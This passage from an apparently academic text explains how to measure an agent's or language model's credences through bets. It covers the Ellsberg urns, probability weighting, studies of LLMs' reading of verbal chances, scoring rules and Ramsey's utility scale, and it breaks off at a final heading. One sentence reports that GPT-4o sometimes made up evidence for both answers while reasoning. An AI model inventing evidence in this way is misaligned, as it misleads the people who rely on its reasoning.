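The larger risk is assuming that the agent weights events as it weights stated chances. This assumption often fails for people. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever color wins. If someone finds a bet on red from the unknown urn as good as a stated 40% chance of winning, and the same for black, the inversion gives two credences that add up to 0.80 rather than 1. Wakker points out that such numbers may combine belief with a dislike of the source of uncertainty. People can also prefer the bet with unknown chances when they feel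 competent about its subject.

People also tend to distinguish less sharply between levels of likelihood when nobody has stated the chances. They treat unlikely events as likelier than they judge them to be, and likely events as less likely. Checking that the credences in E and its negation add up to 1 may miss this, since 0.10 and 0.90 could become 0.20 and 0.80, which also add up to 1. A researcher should therefore also split E into smaller events and check whether the credences in those events add up to the credence in E.

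Comparing the bet directly with a stated chance of the same prize cancels both functions, as a later section explains, but it requires the same assumption about events.

### When the chances are words

A chance stated in words is an intermediate case between a stated number and a real event. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a three-stage test to study how models treat such words.

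Wang and colleagues first gave seven models 35 pairs of numerical gambles from a study of villagers in Vietnam, 256 times each. Most of the gambles had two payoffs above zero, so the design can separate utility curvature from probability weighting. The researchers counted a fit as reliable if it predicted choice shares to within 20 percentage points on average and improved on coin-flipping by at least 10% in log-likelihood. The fits for Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen2.5 (14B) did not meet these criteria. Among the other five models, γ ranged from 0.58 for Mistral 7B to 3.6 for Qwen2.5 (7B), and two of the loss-aversion estimates were at the edge of the permitted range.

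The exponents look more consistent, from 0.43 to 0.60, but that may come from the choice rule. Wang and colleagues assumed that one unit of utility always changes the log-odds by one. Under that assumption, the fit gives a model that chooses erratically a low exponent, which makes the utility differences small, even if the model is not risk averse. The prompts also told the open models not to reason and told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, so the estimates may not apply to models without these restrictions.

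In the next stage, the models chose between a stated chance of 100 dollars and a chance described only by a word or phrase, such as "likely". The stated chance ran from 5% to 95%, and a word's value was the stated chance at which a model chose each option half the time. The prizes were equal, so utility curvature had no effect. People in an earlier study took "likely" to mean 80%, while the models' values for it ranged from 5% to 65%. "Possible", which people put at 60%, was worth about 4% to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they usually chose even a stated 5% chance over a "possible" win.

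"Possible" probably doesn't mean 4% to these two models. They may have avoided the vague option, as people avoid Ellsberg's urn with an unknown mix of balls. The prompt template also always listed the stated chance first and called it option K, so a preference for that letter or position would have lowered the value of every word. A word's value therefore depends on both what the word means to the model and the model's tendency to choose or avoid bets described with it.

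Wang and colleagues describe the ranking of the words as reliable across models and broadly in line with human judgment, which holds for the extremes but not for all the words in between. Every model treated "almost certain" as a probability of at least 83%. But Qwen2.5 (7B) treated "likely" as 5% and "unlikely" as 20%, and Llama 3.1 (8B) treated every phrase from "highly unlikely" to "very likely" as between 31% and 58%.

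Finally, they replaced the numbers in the original gambles with words and fitted the parameters again for the five open models. The two chances in each gamble must add up to 100%, but the words' values rarely did, so they divided each value by the sum of the two. The table shows γ for the original gambles and for those with words in both options. The last column shows the rescaled value of the phrase that replaced 10%, calculated from their word values.

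| Model | γ with numbers | γ with words | Phrases for 10% and 90% | Rescaled value of the 10% phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.75 | 1.48 | very unlikely, almost certain | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 1.33 | highly unlikely, almost certain | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 3.6 | 0.99 | somewhat likely, highly likely | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 0.90 | 1.74 | very unlikely, almost certain | 11% |
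| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 0.87 | 0.66 | somewhat likely, almost certain | 32% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models change their preferences even when the words convey the same probabilities as the numbers. But for three of the five models, by their own values, the probabilities differed. For Qwen2.5 (32B), the phrase that replaced 10% had a higher value than the one that replaced 30%. Some prompts were also incoherent. In Llama's version, for example, one payoff was "likely" and the other "almost certain", although only one could occur.

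Assigning the wrong probability to a phrase can look like probability weighting. Suppose Llama treats "very unlikely" as 10% and weights chances linearly. If the researcher enters 26% for the phrase, the fitted γ must be about 1.9 to bring the weight down to 0.10, and the model seems to neglect small chances. This could explain part of the rise in Llama's γ, but it doesn't explain the rise for Qwen2.5 (14B), whose phrase was worth close to 10%.

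In these models, probability weights estimated from numerical chances do not carry over to chances expressed in words, so a researcher should not use them to correct choices between verbal gambles. The parameters cannot show whether the models understood the words differently or weighted them differently, because the value of every word was inferred from the models' choices.

### Control questions

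Questions outside the choice itself can narrow down the cause. For a gamble that a model seems to undervalue:

1. Record the choice in a fresh conversation, before asking anything else.

2. In a new conversation, show the same gamble and have the model restate the chance as a number. If it turns a stated 10% into something else, it has misread the prompt. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because the reported probability may not be the one that guides the choice. For words and events, it may also move when payoffs appear.

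3. Ask for the expected value of each option. A wrong answer despite a correctly restated chance is an arithmetic error, not a risk attitude.

4. Have the model choose again. If it switches to the option with the higher expected value, it may have skipped the arithmetic the first time, or it may have taken the question as a hint to maximize expected value. To check for a hint, run another version that asks for something irrelevant, such as the largest payoff of each option.

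5. If the chance was a word, replace it with the number the model gave and offer the gamble again. A different choice means that the model does not treat the word like the number it reports for it.

If the model restates the chance correctly, gets the arithmetic right and still makes the same choice, it has probably not misread the gamble. The gambles with two payoffs above zero can then show whether curvature or weighting explains the choice. As described earlier, this case is common among older models.

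### Does a weighting curve describe a mechanism?

A curve can fit a model's choices without corresponding to anything the model computes. Marks and Vollberg found that prospect theory was the best fit for eight of their nine models, partly because it captures the models' preference for the sure option in a tie. A simple tie-breaking rule would produce that preference without any probability weighting. Ge and colleagues call their parameters a "descriptive summary".

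A theory can still be useful as a summary of the data. Cueva treats economic theories as codes and prefers the one that describes the data most compactly, whether or not it is literally true. But the best summary depends on how strictly one penalizes flexibility. Among 179 people who priced gambles in an earlier experiment, Cueva's method assigned 86 to a one-parameter weighting curve with linear utility and 15 to the most flexible version of prospect theory. Cross-validation assigned 26 people to the one-parameter curve and 78 to the flexible version.

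Even in people, the source of the distortion is an open question. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, attribute it to noise in how the brain represents probabilities. They point to data in which 86 people judged what share of the dots in an image had a given color, and overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones although no bets were involved. Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020), in *What are we weighting for?*, suggest instead that decision makers estimate chances from limited experience and sensibly allow for their own uncertainty, while the observer knows the true chance. On both accounts, much of what economists call weighting is a difference in belief.

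Inverting the weighting curve is right if the model distorts a credence only when it acts on it. A decision weight of 0.19 then comes from a credence of 0.10. But if the model distorts stated chances while reading the prompt, a credence it forms by itself isn't distorted. A weight of 0.19 then reflects a credence of 0.19, and the inversion wrongly reduces it to 0.10.

Choices between stated gambles cannot settle which of these happens. A researcher can at least test whether the curve predicts choices it was not fitted to, with new payoffs, new wordings and chances that the model has to work out from evidence. If the curve fails for chances that the model works out, the researcher should not use it to correct bets on events. Without such a test, the researcher should report a range from 0.10 to 0.19 for this bet.

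## Comparing bets that pay the same prize

A researcher who wants to know which of two events an agent finds likelier needs neither its utility curve nor its weighting curve. It is enough to offer the same prize on both events. The agent chooses between 100 points if A occurs and 100 points if B occurs, and gets nothing if the event it chose does not occur. For an expected-utility maximizer, the bet on A is better than the bet on B by

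(p(A) − p(B))·(u(100) − u(0))

The second factor is positive for any agent that prefers 100 points to none, so the product is positive exactly when the agent considers A more likely than B, whatever the shape of its utility curve.

Probability weighting cancels in the same way. If the agent gives a credence p the decision weight w(p), the difference becomes

(w(p(A)) − w(p(B)))·(u(100) − u(0))

and if w always increases with p, the first factor has the same sign as p(A) − p(B). Loss aversion makes no difference either. If a lost bet costs points, the likelier event still gives more weight to the gain and less to the loss, whatever the value of lambda. The proof does require that the agent applies the same weighting function to both events.

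Most bets on events that researchers offer to models have unequal prizes. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), for example, one kind of prompt offers a choice between a sure 100 points and a larger reward if an event occurs. The reward is set so that a risk-neutral agent switches to the bet when the event's probability reaches a chosen value. For a switch at 0.25, the reward is 400 points. The square-root agent values 400 points only twice as much as 100, so it switches at 0.50.

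The statistician Leonard Savage used same-prize choices to define comparative probability. As Neth explains, an agent finds A at least as likely as B, in Savage's sense, if it likes the bet on A at least as much. This works even for people with Allais's pattern of preferences, because it uses only bets with two outcomes. Neth proves that five conditions on such bets hold exactly when the agent's ranking of events is a qualitative probability, an idea that goes back to Bruno de Finetti. In such a ranking:

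- The agent can compare any two events, and its comparisons are transitive.
- No event is likelier than a certain one or less likely than an impossible one, and the certain event is likelier than the impossible one.
- If a third event excludes both A and B, adding it to both sides does not change which side is likelier.

One of Neth's conditions is that the size of the prize must not affect which bet an agent prefers, and this is easy to test. An agent that prefers to bet on A when the prize is one dollar, but on B when it is two dollars, has no stable ranking of A and B.

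### From a ranking to a number

A researcher can turn a ranking into a number by replacing B with a lottery whose chance is stated. Suppose a computer draws one of 128 numbered tickets at random, and the agent chooses between winning 100 points if E occurs and winning 100 points if the draw is one of the first k tickets. The researcher starts with k = 64 and halves the remaining range of k after each choice. The square-root agent, whose credence in E is 0.60, answers as follows.

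| Winning tickets | Choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Bet on E | 64 to 128 |
| 96 | Tickets | 64 to 96 |
| 80 | Tickets | 64 to 80 |
| 72 | Bet on E | 72 to 80 |
| 76 | Bet on E | 76 to 80 |
| 78 | Tickets | 76 to 78 |
| 77 | Tickets | 76 to 77 |

An agent's matching probability for E is the stated chance that it finds exactly as good as the bet on E. Seven comparisons narrow this to a range 1/128 wide, here from 0.594 to 0.602. An agent with the same credence but linear utility would make the same seven choices. So would an agent with the students' weighting curve from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, provided it weights events and stated chances in the same way.

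This search assumes that the agent never errs. Suppose instead that it follows the logit choice rule, with κ and τ both equal to 1. The prize is worth 10 units of utility, so the log-odds of choosing the bet on E over a stated chance q are 10·(0.60 − q). The agent makes the better choice 73% of the time against 64 tickets, but barely more than half the time against 77. It would make all seven choices correctly in only about 3% of searches. A full series of repeated offers is therefore safer, as it is for certainty equivalents. A larger prize also helps, since 10,000 points would make the log-odds ten times as large and leave the matching probability at 0.60.

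### Payment in chances of one prize

A researcher can also ask for the matching probability directly and reward an honest answer. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, build on a classic method by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The agent states a number y, and a computer draws a number r at random between 0 and 1. If r is above y, the agent gets a lottery that wins the prize with chance r. Otherwise it gets the bet on E. With credence p, its overall chance of winning is

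p·y + (1 − y²)/2

which is highest when y equals p. Since the agent can win only one fixed prize, it wants the highest possible chance of winning, whether or not it is risk averse.

The binarized scoring rule, which Pęski and Stewart trace to work by Smith in 1961, follows the same principle. The agent reports y and wins the prize with chance 1 − (1 − y)² if E occurs and 1 − y² if it does not. An honest report again maximizes the overall chance of winning, but it may not be best for an agent that weights the two chances separately instead of combining them into one.

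Under either method, small errors reduce an agent's chance of winning only slightly. An agent with a credence of 0.60 that reports 0.70 under the first method lowers its chance by half a percentage point. Explaining the payments can also make reports less accurate. Pęski and Stewart cite an experiment in which people reported more accurate beliefs when they were told only that honesty would maximize their expected payment than when they were given a description of the binarized rule.

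Rewarding a model's confidence report can also change which answer it gives. Suppose a model gives its best answer to a multiple-choice question a 40% chance of being right, and knows that another option is wrong. The researcher rewards the answer one third of the time and the confidence report, under the binarized rule, two thirds of the time. If the model gives its best answer and reports 0.40, its chance of winning is 0.64. If it picks the option it knows is wrong and reports zero, its chance is 0.67. The random-draw method avoids this problem because its reward increases with the chance that the answer is right.

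### A preference for stated chances

All these methods assume that the agent wants the prize. Neth mentions a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes, so the monk's choices cannot show what the monk believes. A language model may be nearly as indifferent. In a reasoning trace in *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and leaned toward "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

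Position bias can also shift the match, and the mirror correction removes it as before. A harder problem arises if the prize is worth more to the agent when one of the events occurs. If 100 points are worth twice as much when E occurs, the agent's matching probabilities for E and not-E are 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.60 and 0.40. These still add up to 1, so their sum doesn't reveal the problem, and detecting it requires the tests in a later section.

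Suppose an agent's matching probabilities are 0.55 for E and 0.35 for not-E. These add up to 0.90, so they cannot both be credences. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes checking language models using de Finetti's result that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Here, someone who bought the bet on E for 55 points and the bet on not-E for 35 would pay 90 points and always collect 100.

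The most likely explanation is ambiguity aversion, the preference for known chances that people show with Ellsberg's urns. If this lowers both matches and nothing else is wrong, the credence in E is between 0.55 and 0.65. Getting a single number requires a further assumption. Dividing both matches by 0.90 gives 0.61 for E, while adding 0.05 to each gives 0.60.

*Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 experiments with such urns, in which the median share of ambiguity-averse participants was 59%. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023), 55% of 708 Americans preferred a known chance to an unknown one that was always higher. A matching probability can therefore be lower than the event's lowest possible chance.

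People may avoid ambiguous bets partly out of sensible suspicion. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, points out that in the usual experiment somebody else knows the mix of balls, and people may not want to bet against someone who knows more. When Chen removed this difference in knowledge, participants preferred the ambiguous bet. A prompt for a language model should therefore make clear that nobody knows the mix or the outcome.

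### Ellsberg's urns and language models

Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, gave GPT-4 a version with one urn. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. GPT-4 first chose between 100 dollars if the ball is red and 100 dollars if it is yellow. It then chose between 100 dollars for "red or black" and 100 dollars for "yellow or black". In both choices, the first option is better by

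(p(red) − p(yellow))·u(100)

if the utility of nothing is zero, because the chance of black cancels. GPT-4 chose red in the first case and "yellow or black" in the second, as most people do. No credences and no utility function that increases with money fit both choices.

The same model followed expected value in Allais's problems, where the prompt stated all the probabilities. A researcher who measured its risk attitude only on such gambles would have concluded that its bets needed no correction.

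Nobandegani and colleagues also found that GPT-4 made consistent choices when they gave it a general principle of rational choice, though its choices were inconsistent without it. When explaining its second choice, GPT-4 wrongly inferred that a fixed number of winning balls meant a higher chance of winning, so a reasoning error may have contributed to the inconsistency.

*Sparks of Rationality* asked small open models to choose between two urns, where drawing a red ball from either won the same prize. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in an unstated ratio. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. The ordinary version of Olmo3-7B mostly followed the order of the options, which made it look neutral.

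Since the prize was always on red, a model could have chosen the known urn because it thought red was rarer in the other one. The prompt gives no reason to expect this, so it is unlikely, but offering the same prize on black would have settled the question. The preference for the known urn also changed when the experimenters made the models simulate sadness. In Qwen3-4B, a prompt describing a sad mood strengthened the preference, while altering the model's internal activations to represent sadness weakened it. A matching probability can therefore change with a model's simulated mood even if its belief about the event stays the same.

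These tests show which urn a model favors, but not by how much. The two urns are tied for an agent with no reason to favor either color, so a model that always breaks ties in favor of the stated chance would choose the known urn every time. A model that always chooses the known urn might switch as soon as that urn held 24 red balls instead of 25, and its matching probabilities would then be almost unaffected. But if it still chose the known urn with only 10 red balls in it, its matching probabilities would be useless as credences.

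*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* also gave urn gambles to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its analysis assumes that the models maximize expected utility, so it cannot test for ambiguity aversion, as the paper acknowledges. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, which describes the GPT-4o experiment, reports 30 gambles with prizes from 0 to 3 dollars, only eight of which stated the number of balls of every color.

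### Splitting the range of one quantity

One remedy is to compare only bets that the agent dislikes to the same degree. Suppose E is the event that more than 20 mm of rain falls in Lisbon next week. The researcher can split the range of possible rainfall into parts that the agent finds equally likely:

1. Offer the prize either on rainfall below some amount or on rainfall above it, and adjust the amount until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at 24 mm, each side has a credence of 0.50.

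2. Split the lower half in the same way. If the agent is indifferent between "below 16 mm" and "16 to 24 mm", each has a credence of 0.25.

3. Keep splitting the part that contains 20 mm. If the next two splits are at 19.5 mm and 21.5 mm, the credence in less than 20 mm is between 3/8 and 7/16.

The credence in E is therefore between 0.56 and 0.63, and further splits would narrow this interval. The comparison doesn't use any stated chances. If the agent's weight for each range of rainfall is the same increasing function of its credence in that range, then equal weights imply equal credences. These equalities yield numerical credences because the credences in the parts must add up to the credence in the whole. Neth derives numerical probabilities from a ranking in a similar way, by dividing all possibilities into more and more equally likely parts and counting how many of them, taken together,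 are no more likely than the event.

The agent should also be indifferent between pairs of parts that the procedure never compared directly, such as the lowest and highest quarters. If it isn't, one of the splits was wrong or the agent treats some ranges differently from others. An error in the first split affects every later one, so the first split needs the most repetitions. The method requires a quantity with many possible values. It doesn't work for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular theorem is true, unless the researcher compares the theorem with ranges of some other quantity, which could bring back the original problem.

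### Which question would a model rather be scored on?

Same-prize comparisons can also show which of its own answers a model is more confident in. The researcher shows the model two questions with the answers it gave, asks it to pick one answer, and awards a fixed number of points if that answer is correct. No one seems to have run exactly this experiment, but two studies come close.

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, showed models pairs of questions with their own answers and asked which one they were more confident of having answered correctly. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 (405B) on 250 questions from each of 14 sets. The models' preferences were noisy and sometimes circular, so the researchers combined about 15 comparisons per question into a score. One of their methods, the Bradley-Terry model,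 assumes that question i wins against question j with probability

s_i / (s_i + s_j)

and finds the scores s that best fit the results.

To judge the scores, they measured how accurate a model is on the answers it is most confident about, averaged over all confidence cutoffs. Scores from comparisons did better than direct confidence ratings for all five models, by 3.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest for Llama 3.1, at 6.1 points, and smallest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.1. Comparisons have an advantage when direct ratings are coarse, as in earlier work where GPT-4 gave half of all questions a confidence of 0.9. Against a stronger baseline that sampled several answers and ratings per question, the average gain was 1.7 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse with comparisons.

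GPT-4o did better when the prompt included its own answers. Its result fell from 87.2% to 81.9% when the prompt left them out and asked which question was harder. Letting it reason before comparing did not help, partly because it sometimes made up evidence for both answers.

These scores are good for ranking answers, but they are not credences. Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled them so that the top question scored 1 and the bottom one 0, so adding a very easy question could lower the scores of all the others. The models also had nothing to gain or lose, so in each comparison they were reporting their confidence rather than choosing between bets.

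*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses a test that is closer to a bet. In its Delegate Game, a model first sees how many of 50 questions a teammate answers correctly, but not its own score. For each new question, it then chooses whether to answer or delegate to the teammate. If a correct answer is worth the same from either player, the model should delegate whenever it thinks the teammate is more likely to be right. Models delegated somewhat more on questions where their own answer probabilities had been more spread out, with a correlation of about 0.5 at most.

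A researcher could turn this game into a matching procedure by varying the teammate's accuracy until the model delegates half the time. But a model may favor or avoid delegating for reasons unrelated to its chance of winning. Replacing the teammate with a lottery would avoid that problem, but the model might then favor the lottery because its chances are stated.

No published study seems to have tested a language model with the full design, which includes matching probabilities for an event and its negation, both layouts, and prizes of different sizes. Studies so far show that models can make useful pairwise comparisons of their confidence, and that some strongly prefer bets with stated chances when the options are otherwise tied.

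### A protocol for language models

1. Describe both options in the same form. For example: "You receive 100 points if the option you choose comes true, and 0 points if it does not." One option is E and the other is a draw from the first 77 of 128 tickets. Add that nobody yet knows either outcome. Keep the model's role the same throughout, since, as Andrews notes, probabilities from different roles need not agree.

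2. Begin with comparisons that have a clear answer, such as 90 winning tickets against 40, or "E or F" against E alone. A model that often gets these wrong either does not want the points or has not understood the task, and its other choices cannot reveal its credences.

3. Compare E with rival events from other topics, such as an election result or a fact about chemistry. For each rival F, offer the prize on E or F, and separately on not-E or not-F. A model that finds E likelier than F must find not-F likelier than not-E. If it chooses E over F and also not-E over not-F, it prefers betting on that topic, whatever it believes.

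4. Find the matching probabilities of E and not-E with a wide range of ticket numbers. Follow the earlier checklist for layouts, labels and fresh conversations.

5. Repeat the search with prizes of 10 and 1,000 points. The choices may become more or less consistent, but the matching probabilities should stay the same.

6. Count refusals separately for each event and each number of tickets. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024), which asked thirty models about their attitude to risk 180 times each, did this and also shuffled the order of the answers. A refusal does not mean that the model is indifferent. Suppose 100 requests at 77 tickets produce 45 choices of E, 35 choices of the tickets and 20 refusals. E wins 56% of the choices made, but depending on what the model would have chosen instead of refusing, its share could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. The matching probability could therefore be on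 either side of 77/128.

7. Add the matching probabilities of E and not-E, and check whether those of smaller events that make up E add up to that of E. If either check fails and E concerns a quantity, split the quantity's range instead. If E does not concern a quantity and the two matches add up to less than 1, report a range, such as 0.55 to 0.65, and state that it assumes a dislike of unstated chances and no other distortion.

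## Ramsey's method of measuring utility first

Frank Ramsey proposed measuring an agent's utility curve instead of making it irrelevant by offering the same prize on both events. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", he described how to build a utility scale from bets on one evenly balanced event, such as a coin toss, and then use the scale to find the agent's credences in other events. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs many details that the essay leaves out.

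Ramsey considered money bets a sound but inexact way to measure belief. Each extra dollar may be worth less than the one before, people may enjoy or dislike betting, and the offer of a bet may change someone's opinion. A utility scale deals with the first problem.

### Building the scale

The procedure starts with an ethically neutral proposition, N, meaning one whose truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to how good the agent finds the world. "The coin lands heads" is the usual candidate.

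The observer then checks that the agent's credence in N is 1/2. The agent chooses between 100 points if N is true and nothing otherwise, and 100 points if N is false and nothing otherwise. If an expected-utility maximizer with credence p in N is indifferent, then

p·u(100) + (1 − p)·u(0) = p·u(0) + (1 − p)·u(100)

Because the agent prefers 100 points to none, this holds only if p is 1/2. The observer doesn't need to know the utilities, but N must be neutral. If 100 points were worth twice as much to the agent when the coin landed heads, the agent would be indifferent if its credence in heads were 1/3.

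The observer can use N to find an outcome whose utility is halfway between those of two others. Suppose 0 points has a utility of 0 and 100 points has a utility of 1. A sure amount that the agent finds as good as a bet paying 100 points if N and nothing otherwise then has a utility of 1/2. For the square-root agent, this amount is 25 points. For the same agent, a bet that pays 100 points if N and 25 otherwise is as good as a sure 56.25, which therefore has a utility of 3/4. A bet that pays 25 points if N and nothing otherwise is as good as a sure 6.25, which has a utility of 1/4. The observer can repeat this step to make the scale as fine as they like.

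We can now work out the agent's credences from its bets on other events. Suppose the agent finds 100 points if F occurs, and nothing otherwise, as good as a sure 56.25 points. Its credence in F is 0.75, whereas assuming utility is linear in points would give 0.56. The agent finds the same bet on E, the event from earlier sections, as good as a sure 36 points. This lies between the midpoints at 31.6 and 39.1 points, whose utilities are 9/16 and 5/8, so its credence in E is between 0.56 and 0.63.

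An experimenter can also use N to compare utility differences without offering a sure payment. *Notes to Frank Ramsey* (MacBride, Marion and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule that if an agent is indifferent between "a if N, d otherwise" and "b if N, c otherwise", the difference in utility between a and b equals that between c and d. The square-root agent is indifferent between "100 if N, 1 otherwise" and "49 if N, 16 otherwise", so going from 49 to 100 points is worth as much to it as going from 1 to 16. This version suits language models because many of them favor a sure payment when the options are otherwise tied.

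### How a wrong weight spreads

Every number on the scale depends on N having a weight of 1/2 in the agent's choices. Suppose the observer skips the check, and the square-root agent's credence in N is really 0.40. If the better prize is always on N, the midpoints come out too low:

| Utility the observer assigns | Points if N has weight 0.50 | Points if N has weight 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 2.56 |
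| 0.50 | 25 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 56.25 | 40.96 |

The agent still values the bet on E at 36 points and the bet against E at 16. These values give credences of 0.73 and 0.50 on the distorted scale, instead of 0.60 and 0.40.

Moving the prize to the other side of N would reveal this error, because the agent would prefer to have the 100 points on that side. But an agent can be indifferent between the two sides and still give the better prize a weight other than 1/2. Someone who dislikes unknown chances may not care whether a prize is on red or black in Ellsberg's urn, where the mix of colors is unknown, yet treat a bet on either color as worse than a bet with a known even chance.

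The same can happen with a coin that the agent knows to be fair. The agent with linear utility that weights the chance of the better payoff by its square passes Ramsey's check, because the better prize gets a weight of 0.25 whichever side of the coin it is on. Its first midpoint is 25 points, like the square-root agent's, but its midpoint between 25 and 100 is 43.75. If its credence in F is 0.75, it values the bet on F at 56.25 points, and the observer infers from the scale that its credence is 0.87.

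One more comparison can expose both errors. The midpoint of the outcomes with assigned utilities 1/4 and 3/4 should be the outcome with assigned utility 1/2. If the better prize always gets weight q, these three outcomes have true utilities of q², 2q − q² and q, and the midpoint of the first two has a true utility of 3q² − 2q³. This equals q only if q is 1/2, or in the trivial cases of 0 and 1. The agent that squares chances puts the midpoint of 6.25 and 43.75 points at 15.6 points, but its outcome with assigned utility 1/2 is 25 points. Smaller errors are harder to detect. With square-root utility and a weight of 0.45, the midpoint is 18.1 points and the outcome with assigned utility 1/2 is 20.3 points.

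### Running the procedure on a language model

A good N for a language model is the outcome of a coin toss that is unrelated to the scenario in the prompt and that a computer makes after the model has answered. The researcher could also use whether a randomly drawn number is even. A toss that decides which patient gets a treatment would not work, because the model might prefer that one of them get it. To test neutrality, the researcher can offer a choice between "100 points, and the coin lands heads" and "100 points, and the coin lands tails", and repeat this for the other prizes.

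The mirror correction removes a preference for a letter or a place in the list, but not for the word "heads", so half of the prompts should put the better prize on tails.

Exact indifference rarely appears, so the researcher can instead look for the amounts between which the preference reverses. To check N, the researcher keeps the prize on heads at 100 points and varies the prize on tails. If the model prefers heads when tails pays 99 points and tails when it pays 101, its credence in heads is close to 1/2 for any reasonably smooth utility curve. If 120 points on tails match 100 on heads, the credence in heads is 0.52 with square-root utility and 0.55 with linear utility, and the researcher should look for another N.

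The midpoints are also known only to within an interval. If the model takes the coin flip over a sure 24 points but not over a sure 27, the researcher should use both numbers to calculate the range for the next midpoint. With square-root utility, the next midpoint up is between 55.5 and 57.7 points, before adding any error from the new measurement. An error in the utility of the first midpoint is halved in the next one up or down, but it affects the whole scale.

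Ramsey's axioms require an outcome midway in value between any two others. Points are convenient because there is always an amount between any two amounts, whereas there may be nothing midway between a bicycle and a car. If a model has no preference for more points, goods that come in quantities, such as meals for a food bank, are a compromise. A model might also be unable to compare some goods, as Neth notes people sometimes are, and its choices could then look like indifference. Adding a small bonus to one option helps to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare, because an indifferent agent should then prefer that option, while an agent that cannot compare the goods may still be undecided.

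The number of choices matters less for a model than for a person. Measuring seven midpoints with eleven offers each, two layouts, two sides of the coin and 20 repetitions takes 6,160 requests. A person's beliefs and desires could change during an experiment that long, but a model with fixed weights starts each fresh conversation in the same state.

### Do ethically neutral propositions exist?

Bradley defines a proposition P as ethically neutral if, for every proposition Q, the agent finds "P and Q", "not-P and Q" and Q equally good. Bradley concedes that perhaps nothing is truly neutral, but thinks some propositions come close.

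Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, argues that on this definition no proposition about an uncertain matter is even close to ethically neutral. Let Q be "either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it doesn't and I get kicked in the shins". Q can be true whether the coin lands heads or tails, but Q with heads is far better than Q with tails. We can construct such a Q for any proposition whose truth is uncertain.

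Ramsey's own definition avoids this by comparing worlds that differ only in whether a single basic proposition is true. The philosopher J. H. Sobel objected that you might have a bet on that proposition. Elliott replies that the payouts must also be the same in both worlds, so the bet makes no difference. The definition's real problem is that it requires the world to consist of independent basic facts, which few philosophers still believe.

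An experimenter can require neutrality only for the prizes in the experiment. Elliott accepts that this blocks the example of the kick, provided the possible prizes are specific enough, but sees no general reason to expect that any proposition is neutral even in this weaker sense. Elliott therefore proves a theorem that doesn't need neutral propositions. It treats "100 points with heads" and "100 points with tails" as two outcomes that the agent happens to find equally good, and likewise for 0 points. If both 100-point outcomes have utility x and both 0-point outcomes have utility y, indifference about which side of the coin carries the prize means that

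p·x + (1 − p)·y = p·y + (1 − p)·x

so p is again 1/2. The coin may matter a great deal in other circumstances.

The theorem instead assumes that for any two outcomes, there is some proposition in which the agent has credence 1/2, and there are equally good versions of the outcomes, one in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false. Elliott finds this plausible for most outcomes, because someone in the distant past tossed a coin that nobody cared about. In an experiment with a few prizes in points, the researcher can test the assumption by offering choices between "100 points, and heads" and "100 points, and tails".

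Two of Elliott's further conditions are also useful tests. First, every pair of prizes must give the same credence. If the square-root agent's credence in F is 0.75, it should value a bet that pays 100 points if F occurs and 25 otherwise at 76.6 points, because that amount has a utility of 7/8, three quarters of the way from the utility of 25 points (1/2) to that of 100 points (1). Second, the order in which a bet's outcomes appear must not affect its value. Many language models are sensitive to order. Without this condition, the theorem does not guarantee that the credences in F and its negation add up to 1.

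### Bets that nobody could pay

Ramsey's prizes were whole courses of the world rather than points, and he imagined persuading the subject that the experimenter had "the power of the Almighty". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that this would change the beliefs the experimenter wants to measure. For example, someone who comes to believe that a coin toss can decide between sun and snow tomorrow has changed their beliefs about the weather.

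Bradley responds by asking for hypothetical preferences. The subject says which possibility it would prefer to be true, for example sun if the coin lands heads and snow if it doesn't, or the reverse. It doesn't need to believe that anyone can arrange this. It has to reflect on its preferences but never has to state a degree of belief. Bradley accepts that this gives up purely behavioral measurement, which would be "just as applicable to earthworms as to philosophers".

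Jeffrey's objection has less force when the prizes are points, since anyone can make points depend on a coin toss. But Ramsey's worry that offering a bet may change the subject's opinion applies to language models too. A model may take a large prize on a theorem as a hint that the theorem is false. The researcher can check for this by putting the larger prize first on the theorem and then on its negation, and comparing the model's credence in the theorem in the two cases.

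Bradley's solution also has a drawback for language models. Keeling and Street worry that a model's reports of confidence may only imitate human text, and this worry applies equally to its hypothetical preferences. If the model picks the answer that a typical person would give, the scale measures the model's predictions of what people prefer rather than its own preferences.

### Agents with their own attitude to risk

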